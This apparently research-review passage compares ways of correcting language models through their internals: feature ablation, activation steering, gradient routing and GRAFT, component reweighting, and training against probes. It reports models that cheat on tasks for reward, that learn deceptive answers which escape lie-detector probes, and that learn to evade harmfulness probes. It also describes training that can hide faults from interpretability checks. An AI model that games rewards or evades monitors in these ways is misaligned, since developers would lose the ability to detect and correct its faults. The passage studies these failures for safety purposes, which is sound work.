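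In a related experiment, the gain from the same judgement depended heavily on how the model was updated. Yuksekgonul and colleagues already knew the spurious concept, and compared ways of removing it in ten other scenarios. Setting its weight to zero raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. They then enlarged the remaining weights for that class to compensate, multiplying each by 1 + P/R, where P is the total weight removed and R the total that remains. This raised accuracy to 75.0%, about three times the gain from zeroing alone.

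### Practitioners with a steering tool

More recent tools let a user change a component and see the result at once. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers use one to correct CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven of the eight had never adjusted a model's internal activity before. The tool ranked sparse autoencoder features by their influence on one prediction, with example images for each. A slider m, which ran from −1 to 1, changed a feature's activity a to

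a′ = a(1 + m)

so −1 switched the feature off and 1 doubled it. This kind of adjustment is called activation steering.

In the first task, text written over an image caused a wrong prediction. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Participants first studied the ranked features without the slider, then used it. All eight corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. Seven did so by suppressing features, and two tried strengthening features that supported the right answer.

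The perfect success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. One participant corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible, and only one of the eight understood what the slider did to a feature. Both faults were visible in the images, and the researchers acknowledge that success on these easy cases may not carry over to subtle ones.

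The edits also applied to single images, and nobody tested whether they helped or harmed CLIP on others. Three participants said that correcting individual predictions doesn't show that a correction generalises, and three worried about side effects on other components. One suggested that the tool display a global score beside each local result so that users could weigh the two. Without something like this, a steering tool loses the main advantage of component feedback, because the expert sees the effect on one input and has to guess the effect on others.

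These experiments show that people can recognise an irrelevant cue when it concerns gender, names or household objects. None of the judges was a specialist in a demanding subject such as medicine or law, so the experiments don't show whether a radiologist could recognise such a cue among the features of a model that reads scans.

### Whether the SHIFT test was too easy

The biographies may not need anything as elaborate as SHIFT. Gender appears in them mostly through single words such as "she" and "Mr", so features that detect particular words might be enough. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared features from different parts of Pythia-70M in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. The embedding layer, where the model looks up each token before combining it with its context, contains only word-level information. Ablating gender features from this layer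 alone raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86%. Ablating them from the later layers alone gave 84%, and ablating them from both gave 88%.

Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training is simpler and can work about as well as SHIFT, without an autoencoder.

Someone has to know the cue, however, before they can delete the words that carry it. An expert who doesn't suspect a gender cue won't know which words to list, but would quickly understand the problem after seeing 67 influential features, most of them about gender. This is a good argument for inspecting components, though not necessarily for making the correction there, since the expert could use the features to diagnose the problem and let the developer repair the data. Switching off features should have a clearer advantage for cues with no fixed vocabulary, such as overconfidence or a habit of agreeing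 with the user, but the biographies don't test that.

### A language model in place of the expert

Karvonen and colleagues also automated SHIFT. They wanted to measure the quality of autoencoders, not to save expert time, but their results bear on whether the expert is necessary. For each feature, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five passages that activated the feature and five tokens that the feature made more likely, and asked it to score how related the feature was to each concept, from 0 to 4. They then ablated influential features that Claude judged unrelated to the classifier's intended task.

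The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and refined the judge's instructions where its answers differed from their labels. After that, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge often missed real connections, which could lead the developer to remove a useful feature. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so automatic judging could probably achieve higher agreement now.

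They scored each autoencoder by the share of the possible improvement it produced:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced labels − original accuracy)

By this measure, the original SHIFT result before retraining was (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. A single autoencoder of a newer type, placed late in Pythia-70M, reached 90% accuracy, slightly more than Marks and colleagues achieved with autoencoders throughout the model. Better autoencoders may therefore reduce the number of places an expert has to look.

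Karvonen and colleagues extended the test to product reviews, where the two concepts were the product's category and the reviewer's opinion. They also extended it to Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. In Gemma-2-2B, the biography classifier relied mostly on profession, so they reversed the task and removed profession to improve the prediction of gender. With the best autoencoder, accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. These results don't settle whether experts can inspect features in much larger models.

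The version in *SAEBench* (2025), which became a standard benchmark, uses no judge and selects features with a probe trained to predict the spurious cue, such as gender. This is fast, but it needs gender labels, which the original experiment was designed to do without. The benchmark measures how well an autoencoder separates two known concepts, and researchers still use it to compare autoencoders, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

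The benchmark score is unreliable even for that purpose. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recorded it repeatedly while training four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features ablated, the score fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. With only ten ablated, it still fell for two of the four. On artificial data with known features, the score fell as true quality rose when the test removed many features. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate autoencoders. The audit does not apply to the human judgements in the original experiment, but it means a developer has no trustworthy version of this score for choosing the autoencoder whose features the expert will inspect.

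### What ablation misses and what it damages

An expert can judge only the activity that the features describe. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the activity left out, the error ε, accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in the model's activity. They estimated the effects of both the errors and the features, so a developer can at least see when a behaviour depends heavily on activity that nobody can interpret. The errors probably carried little of the gender cue in the biographies, since SHIFT brought the match with gender close to 50%.

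Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a second version of their image classifier that also used information the named concepts left out. It was more accurate on several standard tests, but removing a known spurious concept improved it by only 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the version limited to named concepts. Presumably, some of the spurious cue remained in the unnamed information.

A feature can also look right and do nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature's direction may match a concept perfectly although the autoencoder fails to activate it when the concept is present. Ablating it then changes nothing. The paper proposes a check, for use on a small artificial model with known features:

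specificity = (drop in the target's output) / (average change in all other outputs)

The number is high when an ablation is precise, and near 1 when the target changed no more than everything else. A developer could run a similar check on the citation assistant by comparing the fall in invented references with the change in its other answers.

This check is important because ablating a feature can also remove information the model needs. Even the classifier in SHIFT, which had only one task, probably lost some useful information when the 55 features were removed, since retraining its last layer raised accuracy by another 4.6 points. A research assistant has many tasks, so it could lose more. For example, a feature that responds to the format of a reference may be active when the assistant invents a paper, but the assistant probably also needs it to cite real ones. Weakening the feature may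 be safer than removing it. Gradient routing is meant to avoid the problem by separating wanted from unwanted behaviour during training. A developer could also penalise the feature's activity in further training, but this risks teaching the model to hide the signal.

Finally, a judgement about a feature may not last as long as one about an output or a training example, because feature 22,029 of one model's autoencoder may have no counterpart in the next model. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values can divide its activity into features differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test on an image model that compares how the output changes when a feature is ablated in one autoencoder and when its closest match is ablated in another. The test also covers combinations of up to eight features in the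 second autoencoder, since one feature may correspond to several. Experts can preserve some of their work by recording the reason for each removal, such as "responds to women's names, irrelevant to profession", so that someone else can look for the same cue in the next model.

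## The same labels used to score outputs, filter data or direct updates to components

Methods such as SHIFT change both what a person judges, which is components instead of outputs, and what the developer does with the judgements, which is to edit those components. A cleaner comparison keeps the labels fixed and varies only how the developer uses them. The number of judgements and their quality q then stay the same in the formula for the return on an expert budget, so any difference in the result comes from v, the improvement per judgement.

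Suppose a labeller flags some of a model's attempts as faulty during reinforcement learning. The developer can use the flags in three ways.

| Use of the flags | Flagged attempt | Unflagged attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Lower reward, updates the whole model | Normal reward, updates the whole model |
| Data filtering | No update | Normal reward, updates the whole model |
| Gradient routing | Normal reward, updates only a removable part | Normal reward, updates the removable part and the rest |

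The labeller does the same work in each case. Routing acts on components, but nobody has to inspect or interpret the model's internals. The filtering here is simpler than influence-based filtering because it drops only flagged examples and doesn't search for others that contributed to the fault.

### How gradient routing works

*Gradient Routing* calls its main procedure "expand, route, ablate":

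1. The developer adds neurons to the network, or reserves some existing ones, to form a removable region.
2. During training, the whole network computes every output. When an example carries the label for the fault, a mask blocks or weakens its updates outside the removable region. Other examples update the network as usual.
3. After training, the developer switches the region off. Alternatively, the developer can keep it and switch it on only for certain users or tasks.

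The mask enters through the gradient. Training works backwards from the loss, and the gradient at one part of the network, v, is a sum over the parts u that take v's output as their input. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which depends on the example:

G(v) = sum over u of α × G(u) × ∂u/∂v

Setting α = 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the update to a part of the network, and a negative weight reverses the update's direction. The masks don't affect how the network computes its output, so the removable region and the rest of the network still make each prediction together.

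This shared prediction matters for faulty examples that nobody labelled. *Gradient Routing* proposes that a process called absorption keeps most of what they teach inside the removable region. Labelled examples first create features there that are useful for the fault in general. These features also help predict the unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to correct, so the same features don't form elsewhere.

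Suppose a fault has strength a in the retained part of a model and strength b in the removable part, and faulty examples push a + b towards 1. Half of these examples have labels. If the developer filters out the labelled half, the other half can still push a to 1. Routing instead updates b on every faulty example and a on only the unlabelled half. If a and b are single parameters, b grows twice as fast as a, and training ends with a = 0.33 and b = 0.67.

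However, neural networks multiply weights together, so a part that already responds to the fault also learns faster. If a and b are each the product of two equal weights, and both products start at 0.01, training ends with a at about 0.10 and b at about 0.90. Removing b then eliminates about nine tenths of the fault, even though half of the examples had no label. If only a tenth of the examples have labels, removing b eliminates about six tenths of the fault.

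The calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled faults are alike. If the labeller misses a different kind of fault that b doesn't respond to, b doesn't reduce the error, and the retained part can learn that fault.

### The first experiments

The original experiments, from 2024, used very small models. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The researchers could see which one it had reached only in some episodes, which they labelled. Their network had two modules and a gate that set how much each contributed. The agent earned a reward for reaching either square, and the labels were used only to choose which module to update. Labelled diamond episodes trained one module, and labelled ghost episodes trained the other. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module.

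The alternatives tested against routing were a penalty for reaching the ghost in labelled episodes, and filtering, which kept only the labelled episodes. Routing with labels for 5% of outcomes did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels. The penalised agent learned to avoid ghosts mainly where a label would reveal them. The agent trained with routing still walked onto a ghost that lay on its shortest path to the diamond.

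The saving looks less useful for an expert because labeling 5% of the episodes still takes roughly half a million labels. Training ran for 328 million steps, with at most 32 steps per episode, so there were more than 10 million episodes.

The second experiment compared routing with filtering in a 28-million-parameter language model. The researchers trained it on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about trees, forests and woodland, which appeared in 20% of the stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed the words most typical of those stories to the new neurons. Whenever some of the tree stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 tree stories. When every tree story had a label, filtering was the method most resistant to retraining.

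But the model also performed worse on other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data routed. In a related test on a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Switching off the region raised the loss on general text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on virology text. A short period of further training on general text reversed nearly all of the rise on general text. After that, and after retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

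The failure of an alternative design supports the absorption account. The researchers tested a network with separate modules for tree stories and other stories, only one of which processed each story. Removing the tree module made the model worse at tree stories only when every tree story had a label. When some labels were missing, the other module had to learn from the unlabelled tree stories on its own, so absorption could not occur.

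### Incomplete labels in later experiments

Later studies repeated the comparison with larger models and more realistic text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they switched off the removable region, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have kept the full benefit of all 144 million. But the routed model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

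Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would update each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's parameters. Spanish text updated the removable part much more strongly than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. In the retained part, the two languages produced updates of similar size, which is harder to reconcile with how little Spanish that part learned. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

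Another experiment used routing to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The labels missed some biology, since an article on medicine can contain a lot of it. At any given level of general performance, the routed model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and less than one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Routing needed about 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

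Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested an 800-million-parameter model with a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They measured how much of an ability remained as the fraction of ordinary training a standard model would need to match it. When every example was labelled, routing and filtering gave similar results, although filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects tested. When only half of the training data was labelled, routing left 0.60 of the unwanted abilities and filtering left 0.85. They attribute the difference to absorption but say this still needs direct investigation.

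Routing is therefore better than filtering only when some labels are missing. If an expert could label every faulty example, filtering would remove the fault just as well and more simply. Few experts could do that for a large dataset, so the results with incomplete labels are more relevant.

### GRAFT: routing on a model's own attempts

These language experiments removed knowledge from models that learned from fixed text. A fault such as inventing citations is a habit, and reinforcement learning can strengthen it when the reward is imperfect. The method that Ward and colleagues used on their arithmetic puzzles, published in October 2026 and called GRAFT, adapts gradient routing to this situation. Its two added sets of neurons, a retained adapter and a removable adapter, increase the size of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B by about 0.7%, and the original parameters stay frozen. The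 updates are:

retained adapter: unflagged attempts + anchor attempts

removable adapter: unflagged attempts + 2 × flagged attempts

A flagged attempt updates one adapter instead of two, and the factor of 2 compensates for this. Without it, training would reinforce flagged behaviour less than other behaviour, and the flags would act as a mild penalty.

The advantages also need adjusting. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem. The two flagged attempts each earn a reward of 1, and the two unflagged ones earn 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75. The retained adapter learns only from these two, and on balance they would discourage what the model did. GRAFT therefore subtracts the average reward of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, which gives +0.5 and −0.5.

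Anchor attempts prepare the retained adapter to work alone. The model makes them in a separate training environment with the removable adapter switched off. For the arithmetic puzzles, this environment was a set of programming problems with no way to cheat.

Using the same flags as a reward penalty had only shifted the model to faults that the labeller missed. After the model was trained with GRAFT and the adapter was removed, it cheated on 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before training. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's (the paper's appendix implies 19 points, with rates of 79.2% and 60.2%). When both adapters learned from every attempt and the researchers then removed one, the model solved as many puzzles but still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts. The near-zero rate therefore depended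 on the labels as well as on removing an adapter.

Two methods that don't route updates reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and they gained less on the puzzles than GRAFT did. One used a temporary instruction during training that allowed or requested cheating, and the other temporarily shifted the model's internal activity towards cheating. However, when Ward and colleagues changed the task so that cheating could succeed on only half of the prompts, the temporary instruction matched GRAFT on both measures. Writing an instruction probably takes an expert much less time than labelling attempts, so it is a serious alternative wherever the model can practise the wanted behaviour on some of its tasks.

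### Penalty, filtering and routing side by side

The experiment with Qwen3-8B did not include filtering. Ward and colleagues compared all three uses of the flags on six simple tasks, such as addition and sorting, with a model of 135 million parameters. The labeller recognised some forms of each fault but always missed others. Penalties and filtering almost eliminated the forms it recognised, but the model still produced the forms it missed at high rates. GRAFT left the fewest faults overall but often did worse than the penalty on the task itself.

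This is the closest match to the ideal comparison, but it doesn't isolate routing completely. The tasks were so simple that the researchers couldn't easily design separate anchor environments, so they used the same task with a penalty on flagged attempts. These anchor attempts made up 128 of every 640, so the method was mostly routing with some penalty. Without them, performance on the task fell to near zero in two of the six environments and below the original model's in a third. With Qwen3-8B, leaving them out made no significant difference.

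Researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with supervised learning on recorded attempts at programming tasks. A language model judged that half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. They then tested the trained models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling them to cheat. With the prompt, the model trained with routing never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained with all the cheating filtered out each cheated on about 30% of tasks. A model trained without routing still cheated on about 80% of tasks after the researchers removed one of its two adapters.

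The results under normal prompts are less clear. Filtering with the incomplete labels left more cheating than routing did, but most of the other methods kept the cheating rate below about 5%. One of these, removing an adapter without routing, also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

Absorption may not explain GRAFT's results. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training, probably because the model already earned full reward by cheating in the way the labeller could detect. The removable adapter therefore had little to absorb. This cannot explain the supervised results, where the recordings were fixed. Ward and colleagues also consider a simpler effect, in which the removable adapter makes cheating so predictable that further examples cause only small updates anywhere. In exploratory tests on the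 simple tasks, they did not find the clear separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues reported.

### Adjusting components with 24 labels

Routing experiments use thousands of labels or more, but an expert may have time for only a few dozen. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) tested a method that uses 12 or 24 labelled examples to decide how much each component of a trained model should contribute to its answer. The components were attention heads and MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer.

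The method relies on the fact that a language model's score for each possible answer is a sum of direct contributions from its components. If g₁, g₂ and so on are these contributions, the method gives each one a weight:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

All the weights start at 1, which reproduces the original model. The researchers put three or four of the labelled examples in the prompt and used the rest to train the weights. Training minimises

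−(sum of the log-probabilities of the correct labels) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

where the second term favours weights of zero, so that unhelpful components tend to drop out. The model itself stays frozen, and training takes less than a minute on one ordinary processor.

Suppose a model must classify a reference as real or invented, and three components contribute −1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 to the score for "invented" minus the score for "real". The total is −0.3, so the model answers "real". If the labelled examples show that the first component is unreliable and the second reliable, training might weight the three contributions by 0.4, 1.3 and 1.0. The total is then 0.9, and the answer changes to "invented".

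Components do differ in this way. In Llama-2-7B, the best single component averaged 66.6% accuracy over eight classification tasks, compared with 61.2% for the whole model, although the researchers used the test data to pick that component. The worst component scored 24.5%, far below the 41.7% expected from guessing.

The next table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of different ways to use the same 24 labels. The second column gives accuracy with only three or four examples in the prompt and no other training. Output calibration uses the remaining labels to adjust the final probability of each answer instead of adjusting the components.

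| Model | 3–4 labels in the prompt | All 24 in the prompt | Output calibration | Component reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Component reweighting beat putting all 24 examples in the prompt by 1.6 to 6.0 points. It beat output calibration by only 0.5 to 2.1 points, though Chang and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. Calibration is the fairer comparison for judging the value of working on components, because it learned from the same labels in the same way. On three of the four models, calibration achieved most of component reweighting's improvement over prompting.

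The labels came from standard datasets, and the tasks all had one-word answers. Chang and colleagues did not compare the method with fine-tuning on the same labels, so another use of the 24 examples might work even better. They also measured accuracy, not whether the method removed a particular fault. For the citation assistant, the method could help sort real references from invented ones, but nobody has shown that it could stop the assistant from inventing references.

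### If an expert supplied the labels

In the routing experiments, keywords, fixed rules, automatic classifiers and known data sources provided nearly all the labels. Replacing these sources with an expert would be difficult because there is so much to label. Training Qwen3-8B with GRAFT took at least 51,000 attempts, and the automatic labeller checked every one. An expert could label a sample and use it to train an automatic labeller, but that labeller would miss some faults.

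Routing seems to work fairly well even when some faults are missed. In the simple tasks, Ward and colleagues lowered the share of recognisable faults that received a flag from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT left fewer faults than the penalty at every level, though again it often performed worse on the task.

Which faults the labeller misses may matter more than how many. In the language experiments with artificial gaps and the one with Qwen3-32B, labels were missing at random, so the labelled faults were representative of the rest. An expert's omissions are more likely to follow a pattern. Ward and colleagues tested this in three of the simple tasks by swapping which forms of the fault the labeller could recognise. GRAFT mostly still worked in two of them, but in the addition task the fault rate rose to about 60%. An expert who flags invented titles but overlooks invented author names could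 run into the same problem. Error probes did not carry over between such fields, so a region trained on bad titles might not absorb bad author lists.

The developer also has to know about the fault before the relevant training begins, because routing controls which part of a model learns something. If the finished assistant already invents citations, the developer would have to repeat the training from an earlier version, using routing. Ablating a feature or retraining on corrected data can start from the finished model.

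*Gradient Routing* reports that performance is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights, which makes it hard to balance removing unwanted abilities against losing wanted ones. In GRAFT, unflagged attempts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the task can end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is removed. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models, separated the behaviours less well than added neurons did.

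Routing can fail completely if the fault replaces the wanted behaviour. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model came to cheat on every attempt, so there were no honest solutions for training to reinforce, and the reward penalty did slightly better than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers can combine the two methods, for example by using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. It might be sensible to penalise faults that the expert can recognise in all their forms, and to route those that the expert can recognise in only some forms.

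## Whether training on internal signals spoils them as a check

A probe trained on a limited set of labels can score every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning with little compute, and it may pick up faults that are hard to see in the text. But a model trained to score well on the probe may change until the probe's readings are wrong, while the fault remains. Any automatic grader can be over-optimised in this way, but with a probe the developer may also lose a way of inspecting the finished model.

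### From a probe's reading to a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false claims, including invented citations, in the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models. Their method has five steps:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, split the answers into about 5 million claims and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and judged 23% unsupported. The rest were undecided, often because the two checks disagreed.
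2. Gemma reconsidered each unsupported claim and chose to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini then graded about 660,000 of the retractions and corrections.
3. The researchers trained four probes to reproduce Gemini's labels from Gemma's internal activity. One finds where each claim starts and ends, one estimates the probability that the claim is false, one grades corrections and one grades retractions.
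4. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, and the first two probes flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false. The model writes 32 revisions of each flagged claim.
5. The other two probes score the revisions, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

If c and r are the probes' estimates that a correction or a retraction resolves the error, the rewards are

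correction: c

retraction: 0.65 × (r − λ)

with limits that stop extreme readings from counting fully. The factor of 0.65 makes a good correction worth more than a good retraction, which is easier to learn. The value of λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the revisions and falls when they make up less. With λ at 0.1, a correction scored 0.8 earns 0.8, and a retraction scored 0.9 earns 0.52. The original Gemma also checks that each revision is readable and specific, and a revision that fails earns nothing or a small penalty.

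The main safeguard is that the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, and never read the model being trained. That model therefore gains nothing by changing its internal activity, and can get a false reading only by writing text that causes the probe to misread the frozen copy.

### What the probes achieved and who supplied the labels

The full system, which runs the probes while the model answers and inserts the best of 32 revisions into the answer, reduced false claims by 58% on new questions. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from the inserted revisions making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the revisions resolving the flagged claims. The same probes and inserted revisions reduced false claims by about 31% on the original model, without any training, so training accounts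 for less than half of the full reduction. A developer who removed the probes after training would keep only the 10% reduction.

The probes mistakenly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model kept 29 to 44% of these claims, while the trained model kept almost none, presumably because only corrections and retractions could earn a reward. The 58% figure accounts for this harm, but a research assistant trained this way would sometimes withdraw a real reference.

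The probes were well calibrated on held-out data, so about 70% of the claims they rated 70% likely to be false were false. In use, they caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. When Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write 256 revisions of each claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the detected errors than choosing by Gemma's own scores.

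Scoring revisions with the probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, and assuming one search for each batch of ten claims and each graded revision, those labels would have cost roughly $58,000. With them included, Gemini would have cost about six times as much as the probes for a single run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

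Gemini did almost all of the labelling. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but do not report how often they disagreed with its labels. Gemini also graded the final results using largely the same instructions, so any consistent mistake in its labels could have affected both the training and the test.

### The dispute

Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire who also worked on the probes, makes the general argument for such methods in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath proposes that they look at what each training example would teach the model and choose which parts it learns. In one illustration, a text solves mathematics problems in pirate speech, so training on it teaches both the mathematics and the speech. Sparse autoencoder features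 make the two parts of the update visible, and an expert's request for less pirate speech could determine which part to discard. If this worked for real faults, one written comment could guide thousands of updates.

McGrath accepts that simple versions fail. If the developer deletes the pirate direction from every update, the model learns another way to represent the same thing. McGrath reports better results from methods that do not block what the model learns from the data, a principle Goodfire calls "not fighting backprop", after the procedure that computes gradients. To keep an independent check, McGrath suggests training with lightweight interpretability tools and testing with different, more thorough ones. McGrath calls this solution hypothetical and notes that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

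Critics of training on internal signals object that when a developer penalises an internal sign of a fault and the sign disappears, nobody can tell whether the fault is gone or only hidden. They call the practice "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, credit to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should find out when training on internal signals spoils them as a check before accepting or rejecting the methods. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test.

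One commenter on that post answered that internals differ because they are the last place to look. When training on outputs hides a fault, a developer can still examine the model's written reasoning, and then its internal activity. If training on the internal activity hides the fault too, the developer has nothing left to examine. This point has become stronger since then. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

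The same commenter feared that companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved it harmful. Nanda thought companies were unlikely to use it in the largest models soon, because it would complicate their training systems. Commercial interest has grown, however. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

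### Whether probes stay accurate

Wehner and Fritz tested probes for toxic language on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and either an ordinary text classifier or the probes picked the least and most toxic. The researchers trained the model to prefer the least toxic answer to the most toxic one. They then tested the probes used in training, separate probes kept out of training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a probe scores a toxic answer above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

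| What picked the answers | Toxic answers after training | Probes used in training | Separate probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic answers 23% of the time. The probes stayed more accurate after training on probes than after training on outputs, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. So keeping internal signals out of training doesn't guarantee that they remain useful as a check. But each result came from a single run, which the researchers describe as noisy, and the text classifier, not people, provided the labels.

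They also added the probe's reading directly to the loss, so that gradient descent could lower it directly. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate than after ordinary training, which is consistent with the objection, but new probes remained about as accurate as before. However, the penalty lowered the share of toxic answers only from 38% to 35%.

Nanda expected that new probes would still work after a model was trained against a frozen probe, but worried more that refitting the probe during training might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) compared the two methods. With a frozen probe, the model learned to avoid detection and its answers remained largely harmful. When the probes were refitted throughout training, harmful answers fell substantially, and a new probe could still separate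 harmful from harmless activity at every layer. This is evidence against Nanda's worry, at least for the amount of training in that experiment.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives the clearest support for the objection. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe to detect lies, using 5% of a 65,000-example dataset to stand for careful, expensive labels. They then used the probe to simulate labelling of the rest, ranking undetected lies above the truth and detected lies below it. With reinforcement learning, the model became mostly honest if the probe caught more than about 90% of lies. When the probe caught less than about 70%, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive and most escaped detection. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored honesty in some of these cases. Direct preference optimisation,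 which learns from stored pairs of answers and doesn't let the model try out its own, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

Running probes on a frozen copy of the original model is not a sufficient safeguard. Cundy and Gleave did this too, and their trained model still learned to write text that escaped the probe. The difference from *Features as Rewards* probably lies in the incentives. Cundy and Gleave's labels rewarded successful lies more than the truth, whereas Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured a false claim only if the probes already overrated it. Using Prasad and colleagues' reward probes to choose the best of 32 revisions resolved about 55% of detected errors, whether the probes ran on the frozen copy's activity or the trained model's. The detection probes, which were not used in the reward, caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after. Prasad and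 colleagues acknowledge that longer training could change this.

The citation assistant could be more like the lie-detection experiment. If annotators prefer neat references, one part of the reward encourages the assistant to invent papers, and the probe penalises only the ones it detects.

### Reward, selection, ablation and evaluation

The objection is strongest when the internal signal is used as a reward or as part of the loss, because the model then gets repeated feedback on what raises or lowers the signal. The risk grows if the probe misses many faults, if something else rewards the fault, or if training continues for a long time.

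Using the signal to select data is usually safer. Concept influence only ranks training examples, and the model never receives a score for its own activity. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* matches a change in behaviour to the training examples that resemble it in the model's internal activity, then tests the match by editing the data and retraining. In Wehner and Fritz's first experiment, a probe also selected the training pairs, and their probes still worked after training. But if the developer repeatedly selects from the model's newest answers and trains on the selection, the probe works much like a reward.

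Using an internal signal only to choose which component to ablate doesn't push the model to hide the behaviour, provided training stops there. If the whole model keeps training afterwards, it may rebuild the behaviour elsewhere, as with McGrath's deleted pirate direction. GRAFT also avoids pushing the model to hide the behaviour, because it takes its labels from outputs and lets flagged attempts keep their normal reward.

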